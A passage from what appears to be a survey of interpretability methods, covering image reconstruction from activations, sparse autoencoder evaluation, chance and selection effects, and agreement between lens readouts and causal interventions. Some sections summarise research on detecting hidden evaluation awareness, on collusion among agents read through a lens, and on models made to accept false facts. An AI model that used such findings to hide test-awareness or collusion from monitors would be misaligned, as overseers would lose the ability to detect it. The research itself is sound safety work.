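Before projecting anything, it's worth giving the generator the unprojected vector x. If the original image doesn't come back even approximately, missing details in the picture for Px are no evidence that the subspace lacks them. FeatInv provides a good example, because Neukirch and colleagues tried both complete feature maps and their averages over all places in the image. They passed the generated images back through the classifier and counted how often it gave the same class as for the original. They also generated images from a prompt that only named a class, and counted how often the classifier recognized it:

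| Input to the generator | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete feature map | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Averaged feature map | 22% | 18% | 23% |
| Name of the class | 68% | 71% | 72% |

These classifiers compute the class from the averaged map, so the average must contain enough information to determine the class. The low scores in the second row therefore reflect a failure of the decoder. These images also looked natural only when a general text prompt for a high-quality picture strongly guided the generator.

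Drawing several images from the same Px with different random seeds reveals some of the details the generator invented. If the coat is brown in one image and black in the next, Px doesn't determine its colour. A detail that appears in every image may still be invented, because a generator trained only on pictures of dogs on grass may draw grass every time. Images compared before and after an edit should share a seed, so that chance doesn't add differences. Neukirch and colleagues did this when they reduced one concept subspace of ConvNeXt's feature map to a quarter of its strength. They drew five pairs of images, using the same seed within each pair, and took the median difference at every pixel. For photographs of indigo buntings, the changes from three subspaces fell mainly on the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

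Using a second generator can expose biases specific to the first. This works best if the two were trained on different images. If most dogs in both training sets are brown, both generators will produce brown dogs even when the feature being rendered doesn't encode colour.

One can also encode the generated image again and compare the new vector x̂ with Px, separately inside and outside the subspace. Suppose the generator draws a brown dog from (3, 0), and the encoder turns the picture into (2.9, 0.9). Inside the subspace, 2.9 is close to 3. Outside it, the picture has a value of 0.9 where Px had 0, so the generator has added a colour. The cosine similarity to Px is still 0.96, which is high enough to look like a success despite the added colour.

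Generating an image from a random subspace of the same size shows how much the result depends on the choice of subspace. Projecting a vector onto k random dimensions out of d preserves, on average, k/d of its squared length. With 768 of 1,024 dimensions, the projected vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the original, so the two vectors could easily produce similar images. If a random subspace also gives a recognizable penguin, the penguin is poor evidence that the chosen subspace represents objects. Oldfield and colleagues compared their subspaces with alternatives numerically, but didn't show images from random ones.

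A high similarity after re-encoding, both inside and outside the subspace, doesn't show that the generated image is the right one, because many images have nearly the same vector. The similarity also doesn't reflect invented details that the encoder doesn't represent. If the encoder doesn't represent the number of a dog's toes, a generated dog with seven toes can score as high as one with the correct number.

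A match can also come from much simpler information than the activation contains. In the FeatInv comparison, images made from a class name alone scored higher on ResNet50 than images made from ResNet50's complete feature maps, so a class match shows little about whether the generator used anything else in the activation. The ResNet50 score was also higher for images made from SwinV2's features (77 percent) than for images made from ResNet50's own, so the score doesn't show that an image reflects anything specific to one network.

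A high similarity score is even weaker evidence if the decoder optimizes it directly. Shirahama and colleagues used the vectors of captions as targets. The generated images had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to the captions, compared with 0.25 for the photographs the captions described, but the generated images looked completely different from those photographs. In this version of CLIP, captions and images occupy different regions, and the researchers conclude that no real images lie near the captions' vectors. Their decoder worked much better on vectors of real images that they had lengthened or shortened by 20 percent, which suggests that it fails mainly in regions without images.

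Nor can any of these checks show whether the network uses the subspace.

### Editing one feature and rebuilding the image

An edit can avoid many of these problems if it leaves most of the activation in place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use this idea to interpret sparse autoencoder features. Their method, RecSAEI, starts with an image that activates a feature and changes the activation h of a patch to

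h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Here z is the feature's activation, w is its direction and γ is the factor by which the researchers scale the feature. Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 4 makes it four times as strong. The researchers edit only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation, run the encoder's last layer, and pass the result to the decoder of a representation autoencoder. Everything else about the bird or car stays in the input, so the decoder doesn't have to supply it.

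Photographs that strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also flying or had prominent tails. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature, the tail in the generated image became whiter, which supports the explanation that the feature represents tail colour.

They tested such explanations with a task similar to the one that Borowski and colleagues had given people. They took 1,000 features for each combination of image collection and encoder, and made five pairs of new photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair had similar activations overall, but one activated the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to pick that photograph after receiving one of five kinds of explanation. Chance accuracy was 50 percent. For features of DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection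 of bird photographs, and on ImageNet, the results were:

| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Top examples are photographs that strongly activate the feature, with the active regions marked.

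On NABirds, the edited images raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while photographs that barely activate the feature raised it by 6.7. The low-activation photographs also helped more in the other seven combinations of collection and encoder. They need no decoder, and every detail in them is real. But the test favours photographs, as did the experiments with synthetic images, because its questions are also about photographs.

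The edited images still seem to improve accuracy. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations when Gu and colleagues added them to the top examples, and in seven when they added them to the top and low-activation examples together. But the researchers didn't test images in which they had edited a different feature, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from the particular edit and how much from seeing more versions of the top examples. In a smaller test with 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra had to put the explanation into one sentence and then choose using only that sentence. Adding the edited images to the top and low-activation examples changed its accuracy from 67.3 to 67.1 percent, compared with a change from 69.4 to 72.9 percent when it used the images themselves. Either the edited images contain information that is hard to express in a sentence, or they help with visual matching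 more than with identifying the feature.

On ImageNet, the edited images lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so this drop is clearer than the gain on NABirds. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier, which could explain a small benefit but not a loss. Perhaps the decoder made changes mostly unrelated to the feature, and GPT-5.6-Terra interpreted them as the feature's meaning. With a different encoder, SigLIP 2, the edited images raised accuracy on ImageNet by half a point, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the loss.

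Gu and colleagues also re-encoded the edited images to check whether the feature had changed as intended. Features of individual patches moved in the right direction in only 64.4 percent of edits, compared with about 50 percent for random changes. When the feature didn't move in that direction, the image is a poor guide to its meaning.

The agreement was higher, at 87.0 percent, for features of the activation that summarizes the whole image. The decoder doesn't take this activation as input, so Gu and colleagues changed it indirectly by steering many patch features that influence it. The resulting picture shows one combination of patch features that raises the target feature, but others might raise it too. For one of these whole-image features, the edits made car headlights taller and brighter in several photographs.

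The choice of combination made a large difference. At one steering strength, following the plain gradient raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the encoder, but the image collapsed, and when it was re-encoded the feature was 18.5 lower than without the edit. At the same strength, a combination of 256 patch features raised the target feature by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 after re-encoding.

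## How selection and chance make a rendering look meaningful

The combination of features to steer is one of many choices that researchers make before a reader sees a rendering. Others are:

- the component, such as one neuron or feature out of tens of thousands
- the layer
- the position in the text
- the number of tokens to print from each ranked list
- the random seed, which affects synthesized images, sampled sentences and trained autoencoders
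- the example, such as the prompt or photograph that appears in the paper

Researchers can't print everything, so they have to choose what to show. This becomes a problem when they choose after looking at the results, because each additional option makes it more likely that something striking will appear by chance.

### Sixty striking words by chance

Suppose that a model has 60 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A researcher applies a lens to a text of 100 tokens and prints the top ten tokens at every layer and position. This gives

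60 × 100 × 10 = 60,000 displayed tokens

Suppose also that the researcher would find any of 100 words interesting, such as "lie", "secret" and "test". If the lens picked tokens uniformly at random, each displayed token would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of these words, and together they would appear about 60 times. Even a single word chosen in advance would appear somewhere in about 45 percent of such texts. Looking in fewer places makes such matches much less likely. At one position and 20 layers, both fixed beforehand, the chance of seeing at least one of the 100 words is 18 percent, and the chance of seeing one particular word is 0.2 percent.

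Real readouts are far from uniform. Some tokens rank high in almost every text because of biases in the lens, and words related to the topic are much more likely than others. The readout of a passage about a court case may well include "lie" and "secret" even if the model represents nothing about its own honesty. The number expected by chance can therefore be well above or below 60, depending on the text and the list of words.

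The displayed tokens aren't independent. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a word that ranks high at layer 30 will often still rank high at layer 31. Neighbouring positions have similar activations, and several spellings of a word tend to appear together. If striking words appear 60 times in a text on average, and the tokens are independent, the standard deviation is about 8 and a text with 120 appearances would practically never occur. But if striking words always come in runs of 20, the average is three runs per text, and about 8 percent of texts would have the six or more runs needed to reach 120.

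No simple formula gives the right expectation, so the researcher has to measure it with a matched control prompt. The control differs from the original only in the property of interest and is read with the same lens at the same layers and positions. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, found words related to deception among the top ten tokens, in at least one of 20 layers, for 86 of 100 agents instructed to collude and for 33 of the same 100 given honest instructions. Without the control result, a reader could easily take any such word as a sign of collusion.

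A control can also make the absence of a word more informative. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that a model takes a statement to be false. In the original model, false statements raised the falsity readout well above its baseline without such a statement, which shows that the lens can detect falsity in this setting. In a model trained to accept facts inside a tag in the prompt, the readout was about the same for false facts as for true ones. Another model, trained on different false facts, still gave the falsity signal for false facts outside its training, so the training hadn't simply made the lens stop working.

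### One neuron with three meanings

A neuron can seem to have a meaning that holds only in the collection of texts from which its examples were chosen. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

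To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators lists of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. The annotators didn't know whether a list was random or contained the sentences with the highest activations:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Highest activations along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
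| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences clearly have something in common, but this is equally true for directions that nobody had reason to think meaningful, so a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is special. Relying on a single annotator is also risky, since at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random lists (last row).

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences farthest in any direction within a collection are therefore often similar to one another. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Italy lie in the Alps and those of Australia in the tropics, so someone who knew only one of the two countries might conclude that "north" means mountains or heat.

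Some meaning did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 percent of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23 percent in one set of Wikipedia passages. It happened in both collections, and in the same direction, for 5.9 percent of pairs, compared with about 3 percent expected if the two collections were unrelated. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have immediately ruled out "songs" for neuron 221.

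### Features of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In 200 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone should produce ten positive results on average.

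The same paper gets a result like the salmon study's by analysing a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these. Results are harder to rule out when they are far better than chance but no better than the same method gets on a random network. A probe on the random BERT also did better than chance, presumably because different words still produce different activations after passing through random layers.

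In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used the explanation to predict whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

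For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise, so that "dog" never had the same vector twice. This suggests that explanations for the random network score well because it still gives "dog" similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can devote a feature to them. The explanation "activates on the word dog" then correctly describes the feature, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

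Heap and colleagues could instead tell the networks apart by measuring how many different tokens activated a feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which would fit their becoming more abstract, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Two earlier studies had found that autoencoder scores did separate trained from random networks, one using a single-layer transformer and the other using chess models. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. They suggest that the chess result differs because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare as most words are. Their result counts against using the average score as evidence of learned computation, but many individual features may still reflect it.

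### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. In their main comparison, these partly random baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 on automatic explanations, compared with 0.90 after full training, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding a single feature that indicates a concept such as sentiment. On a test of editing facts (for example, making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French), the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72.

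How random these baselines were matters a great deal. The best results on explanations and editing came from a version whose feature directions could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. If r is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6u meets this condition. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in these experiments, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 along a learned direction leaves plenty of room for learning. The stricter versions kept either the feature directions or the patterns of inputs that activate the features completely fixed:

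| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The strict baselines did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training does improve both. Training made little difference to the search for a single feature, which takes the best of 73,728 features for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many candidates, some will fit by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

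Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, propose also checking whether a feature returns after retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted a feature as returning if another run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature returned in about 75 percent of runs. Most features returned in either nearly every run or hardly any. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones.

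This check should catch many features of the loosely constrained baseline, because if two runs start from unrelated random directions and both lean towards the same u, the cosine between the results is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It could miss the features of a random network, since two autoencoders trained on the same random network could both find the feature for "dog". A feature that fails the check isn't necessarily meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs together covered much the same subspace, so each run may just divide it up differently.

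Small differences between autoencoders can also be noise from the evaluation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same autoencoder five times with different seeds. For automatic explanations, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 to be reliably different. If this holds for the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is real but small. Other measures were much less reliable. One, which tests whether removing certain features affects only the intended concept, averaged 0.094 at one setting, where two scores had to differ by at least 0.083. At another setting, its score got worse the longer the autoencoder trained.

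Chanin also trained four similar variants of an autoencoder from three seeds each. On many of the measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who repeated the comparison with a new seed would probably have reported a different best variant.

### A peak that moves by fifteen layers

The choice of measure can change a conclusion even if the readouts stay the same. Common measures often give conflicting results about autoencoders, as Chiaburu and colleagues found for vision models. The same can happen with a measure as simple as the rank of a word.

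In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in 20 languages. Some questions required the model to use the language of the passage, while a control question asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. Mazaheri then compared how high the Jacobian lens ranked the name of the language in the two cases. If r is the rank and V is the size of the vocabulary (248,320 tokens), two reasonable measures are

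percentile = 1 − (r − 1)/(V − 1)

logarithmic score = −log₁₀ r

They treat the same improvement very differently:

| Change in rank | Gain in percentile | Gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| From 25,000 to 2,500 | 0.0906 | 1.0 |
| From 25 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1.4 |

The task made the greatest difference at layer 26 when measured by percentile, but at layer 41 when measured by logarithmic score. It improved the rank about 3,000-fold on average at layer 41, compared with 17-fold at layer 26. Both calculations are correct, but the percentile mostly reflects a word rising from the bottom of the vocabulary to somewhere in the middle, which a list of the top ten tokens would not show. A paper that used only one of the measures could still confidently name "the layer where the language appears."

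A second problem came from the prompts. To answer the question about the language, the model needed a table that assigned a letter to each candidate language. Mazaheri put the table in the control prompt too, because otherwise the language's name would have appeared in only one of the two prompts. In a deliberately flawed version that left the table out of the control prompt, the effect was 26 percent larger. The extra effect was statistically clean and in the expected direction, so the results alone would not have revealed the flaw. A leading space can matter too, because "Spanish" with and without one are different tokens. On one model, one form produced 0 successes in 36 and the other produced 10.

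Selection also raises the accuracy expected by chance. Random guessing among 20 languages should be right 5 percent of the time, but when Mazaheri shuffled the labels and still selected the best-scoring layer, accuracy reached 9 percent. The real probe scored far higher, between 57 and 81 percent. A score of 8 percent would have seemed meaningful compared with 5 percent, even though selection alone could produce it.

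Random seeds had a larger influence. In one set of experiments, Mazaheri patched 42 components with activations from other, randomly assigned texts and tested which patches changed the readout. Four random assignments gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant all four times. Most of the components that varied were single attention heads with very small effects. Even with a standard correction for multiple tests, a paper that used only one assignment would have listed up to nine components that were not significant under all four.

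### Tests with a known answer

These comparisons would be easier if researchers knew what a correct rendering looks like, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions, drawn from 3,200 that occurred with very different frequencies. Four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while one of the others found 3 out of 3,200. These results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from mostly wrong directions. The percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike the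 concepts in real text.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized that it was being tested, and to avoid mentioning tests in its written reasoning as far as possible. They then used methods made for the original model, without any information about the sign, to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

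The Jacobian lens had 22 versions, which compared words about evaluation with words about ordinary use or with neutral ones in different ways. Donnelly and colleagues scored them by AUC, the probability that a random response with the sign gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The results just before the model began to reason were:

| Prompts | Best of 22 versions | Anthropic's version |
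|---|---|---|
| Conversations with users | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The best version looks moderately useful, but Donnelly and colleagues could identify it only because they had the sign as a label. They had also tried 11 positions. An auditor of an ordinary model has no such label and might well choose Anthropic's version, which was barely better than chance. The BBH scores are also doubtful because every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 and 0.519.

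Linear probes did no better, with a median AUC of 0.661 for the best of ten. The best of 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle reached 0.632. The same question scored 0.362 with the oracle's special training switched off, but this comparison overstates how much the training helps, because the question was the one that worked best for the trained oracle. When Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of the 18 for the untrained version too, it scored 0.580. An AUC far below 0.5 also carries information, and reversing the answers behind the 0.362 would give 0.638, slightly more than the trained oracle.

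The sign is an imperfect measure of what the model recognizes. It appeared mostly with prompts that looked like exam questions and rarely with harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes wrote that such requests were tests. The idea of a test did affect the sign, since it almost disappeared when the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation. A model never trained to display the sign would probably be harder to test with these methods, because the training may have strengthened whatever they detect.

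### What to report with a rendering

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which question an explanation answers, giving its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a rendering, that means reporting:

- How many components, layers, positions, tokens and examples the researchers looked at, and by what rule they picked the ones shown. A few randomly chosen cases next to the best ones give an idea of the typical quality.
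- Which words or visual patterns would have counted as a success, including their spellings, and whether the researchers decided this before looking.
- The same rendering for a matched control prompt, with any names or labels printed in both prompts or in neither.
- The same rendering for a random direction and a network with random weights, after an equally thorough search. A random direction tests whether the component is special, and a random network tests whether the result depends on training at all.
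- Results from a second dataset, a second measure and several seeds, with the full range.
- A case where the property is known to be present, especially if the claim is that a model lacks it.
- Results on examples that played no part in the selection. Mazaheri picked a layer using a pool of 25 texts and then patched it on 55 others, where the effect on the model's answers was 0.36, compared with 0.40 in the original pool.

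## Whether renderings agree with causal interventions

A word can pass every check for selection and chance and still play no part in what the model does. To find out whether it does, researchers render a component, predict how the model's behaviour should change if the component carries the concept, and then change the component. There are four possible results, and published studies contain examples of each:

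| | Changing the component has the predicted effect | Changing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The rendering shows the concept | After a swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby", Claude names rugby as the sport it chose | After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", Claude still continues a Spanish text in Spanish |
| The rendering does not show it | A vector makes Llama name capitals that the logit lens did not find at any layer | After a swap of one number for another, Claude still breaks its lines at the same width |

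### Swapping one word for another

The best evidence of agreement comes from the Jacobian lens (J-lens). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude wrote "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, Claude wrote "Rugby" instead.

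A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in an activation h. If the matrix V has the two J-lens vectors as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V⁺h, and the new activation is

h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ contains the same two numbers in reverse order. An activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" ends up with 0.5 and 3. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was.

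Gurnee and colleagues repeated this swap for 14 categories, using only targets outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88 percent of trials.

On its own, this result is less impressive than it sounds, because the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is calculated from the changes that make the model more likely to produce that word. Adding the vector should therefore help produce the word regardless of where the model normally stores sports. A better test starts from a direction that researchers found without the lens.

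To get one, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to a request such as "Tell me about rugby", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into its J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They repeated the swap with each part, after rescaling all the changes to the same size:

| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five answers |
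|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The small part that the lens can read therefore affected the answer much more than the large remainder did. The rescaling favours the small part, because variance grows with the square of length and the remainder is naturally almost four times as long. But a related experiment suggests that size doesn't explain the difference. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, injected a concept while it read the message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space part led to correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did, while the remainder led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

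Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, and the remainder's effect fell from 5 percent to zero. They conclude that the remainder affects the answer only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This result partly follows from using a task that ends with naming the concept. Near the output, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the row of the unembedding matrix that scores "Rugby", so holding its coordinate fixed there would make it hard for the model to produce the word by any route.

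### Swapping a step that the model never writes down

Two-step questions avoid this problem because the swapped word is not the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

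The "spider" vector might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes the number.

They then built directions for the intermediate concepts from other prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. On 90 questions, the results were:

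| What they swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the other direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder had a considerably larger effect here than in the naming task. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the intermediate concept's J-space coordinates fixed. Fixing the coordinates for "spider" doesn't prevent the model from saying "6", so this drop is better evidence that the effect passes through the J-space.

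Agreement was less consistent when one swap had to work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as it should. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best when the original activation pointed strongly along the concept's J-lens vector, which was most often the case for countries and least often for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for their tokens. The swap would fail in either case, so its failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

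### The same information in different tasks

As with "Spanish", a concept can be readable in several tasks and matter in only some of them. In the experiment on line lengths, however, the readout and the swap agreed in every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of a certain width and replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Effect of the swap |
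|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Lines still break at the same place |
| State the length of the line | At 20 positions in the text | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At still more positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The table describes one passage, and the results were similar across eleven passages. The last task is the most informative because Claude never wrote the number but still needed it to find the letter.

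In the first task, Claude must have had some measure of the length that the lens could not read and the swap could not change. Both tests used the same J-lens vectors, so both would miss anything stored along other directions. Null results from a lens and from an intervention built from that lens are therefore not independent evidence.

### Steering towards answers that the lens does not find

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find answers that the logit lens could decode but steering could not produce. The opposite was more common, with steering producing answers that the logit lens could not decode.

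Nadaf steered with function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the average activation at the end of prompts with worked examples, minus the average for the same prompts without them. Adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task as if it had seen some. The study covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. A task counted as steerable if steering gave the right answer more than 10 percent of the time, and as decodable if the lens had the answer's first token in its top ten more than 10 percent of the time at some layer. The 72 combinations of task and model divide as follows:

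| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The lens and steering agreed in 59 of 72 cases. One of the largest disagreements was over capitals in the base version of Llama. With the best prompt wording, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens found it in at most 5.6 percent of cases at any layer.

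These two numbers come from different runs of the model. The lens read activations from unsteered runs, in which Llama named the right capital only 8 percent of the time. In most of those runs the model was not about to name the capital, so a readout without it was accurate. The result shows that an empty readout doesn't reliably indicate what a vector could make the model do, but it leaves open whether the lens would miss the capital in a run where the model gets it right.

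Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's success rate on object colours from 1 to 92 percent. In base Llama, its success rate on capitals never rose above 8 percent. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma change how attention or the MLPs operate without encoding the answer in a form the lens can decode.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. If 88 percent of the steered outputs had begun with the capital, the lens should have shown it there. Perhaps the capital usually came a little later. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored on the answer's first token at a single position. The scoring is even more lenient for the task of giving a word's first letter,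 which accounts for three of the ten disagreements. If the answer is "A", apparently any output that contains this letter counts as correct.

The function vectors themselves were also hard to read. Even when steering with them was more than 90 percent accurate, projecting them into the vocabulary gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Judging the vectors by these lists would have meant rejecting ones that work. Nadaf infers that they encode instructions for a computation instead of answers. This makes sense, since a vector for the past tense has to produce "walked" from one word and "sang" from another, and so shouldn't point strongly towards either.

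### Ten disagreements or fourteen

Nadaf then checked whether better decoders could find the missing answers. With the first, a simplified tuned lens, 13 of 14 disagreements remained, although the earlier count was only ten.

Nadaf doesn't explain the difference, but a change in how one task was scored would account for it. The task is to rewrite a phrase with the opposite sentiment. For the first count, the lens succeeded if the activation leaned towards the right sentiment. Guessing is right about half the time, so the lens would almost always pass a 10 percent threshold. For the second count, the lens apparently had to find the first token of the answer, as in the other tasks. This would move four combinations from "both work" to "only steering works", which gives 14. It would also reduce the cases where only the lens works from three to two, which matches the second set of results.

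The simplified tuned lens can scale and shift each number in an activation, but unlike the usual version it can't combine different numbers. This restriction makes its failure weaker evidence that the answer is missing, because a more limited decoder will miss more of what is there. Nadaf argues that the restriction makes the evidence stronger.

The second decoder was a small neural network with two layers, which Nadaf trained to name the answer from an activation and tested on inputs it had not seen. A control network learned from shuffled answers. An answer counted as decodable only if the real network found it in more than 10 percent of cases and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. By this standard, five of the ten original disagreements disappeared:

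| Task and model | Logit lens | Trained network | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter, Gemma (instruction-tuned) | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| First letter, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 5% | 49% | 31% |
| Capitals, Llama (base) | 6% | 40% | 13% |
| Broader category of a word, Llama (base) | 2% | 44% | 18% |
| Capitals, Mistral (instruction-tuned) | 6% | 12% | 1% |

In these cases the activations did contain information about the answer, in a form that the logit lens couldn't read.

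Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but three of them concern the colours of objects. That task has only about eight answers, so a top-ten list can include all of them. The real and control networks both scored above 80 percent, and the comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

The trained network also missed answers that were present. For past tenses on the base version of Mistral, the logit lens found the answer every time and the network never did, probably because the correct words had not appeared as answers in its training data. Its failure in the remaining two cases, first letters and synonyms, is therefore weak evidence that the answer was absent.

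Nadaf also states that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task and model, but the detailed results contain exceptions. For example, the lens scored 100 percent and steering 92 percent for translation into Spanish on the base version of Mistral.

### Similar shifts in the readout, different effects on the answer

A rendering and an intervention may agree about whether a component matters but disagree about how much. Mazaheri tested this with the passages in different languages and the letter tables. Qwen3.6-27B had to answer each question with the letter for the passage's language.

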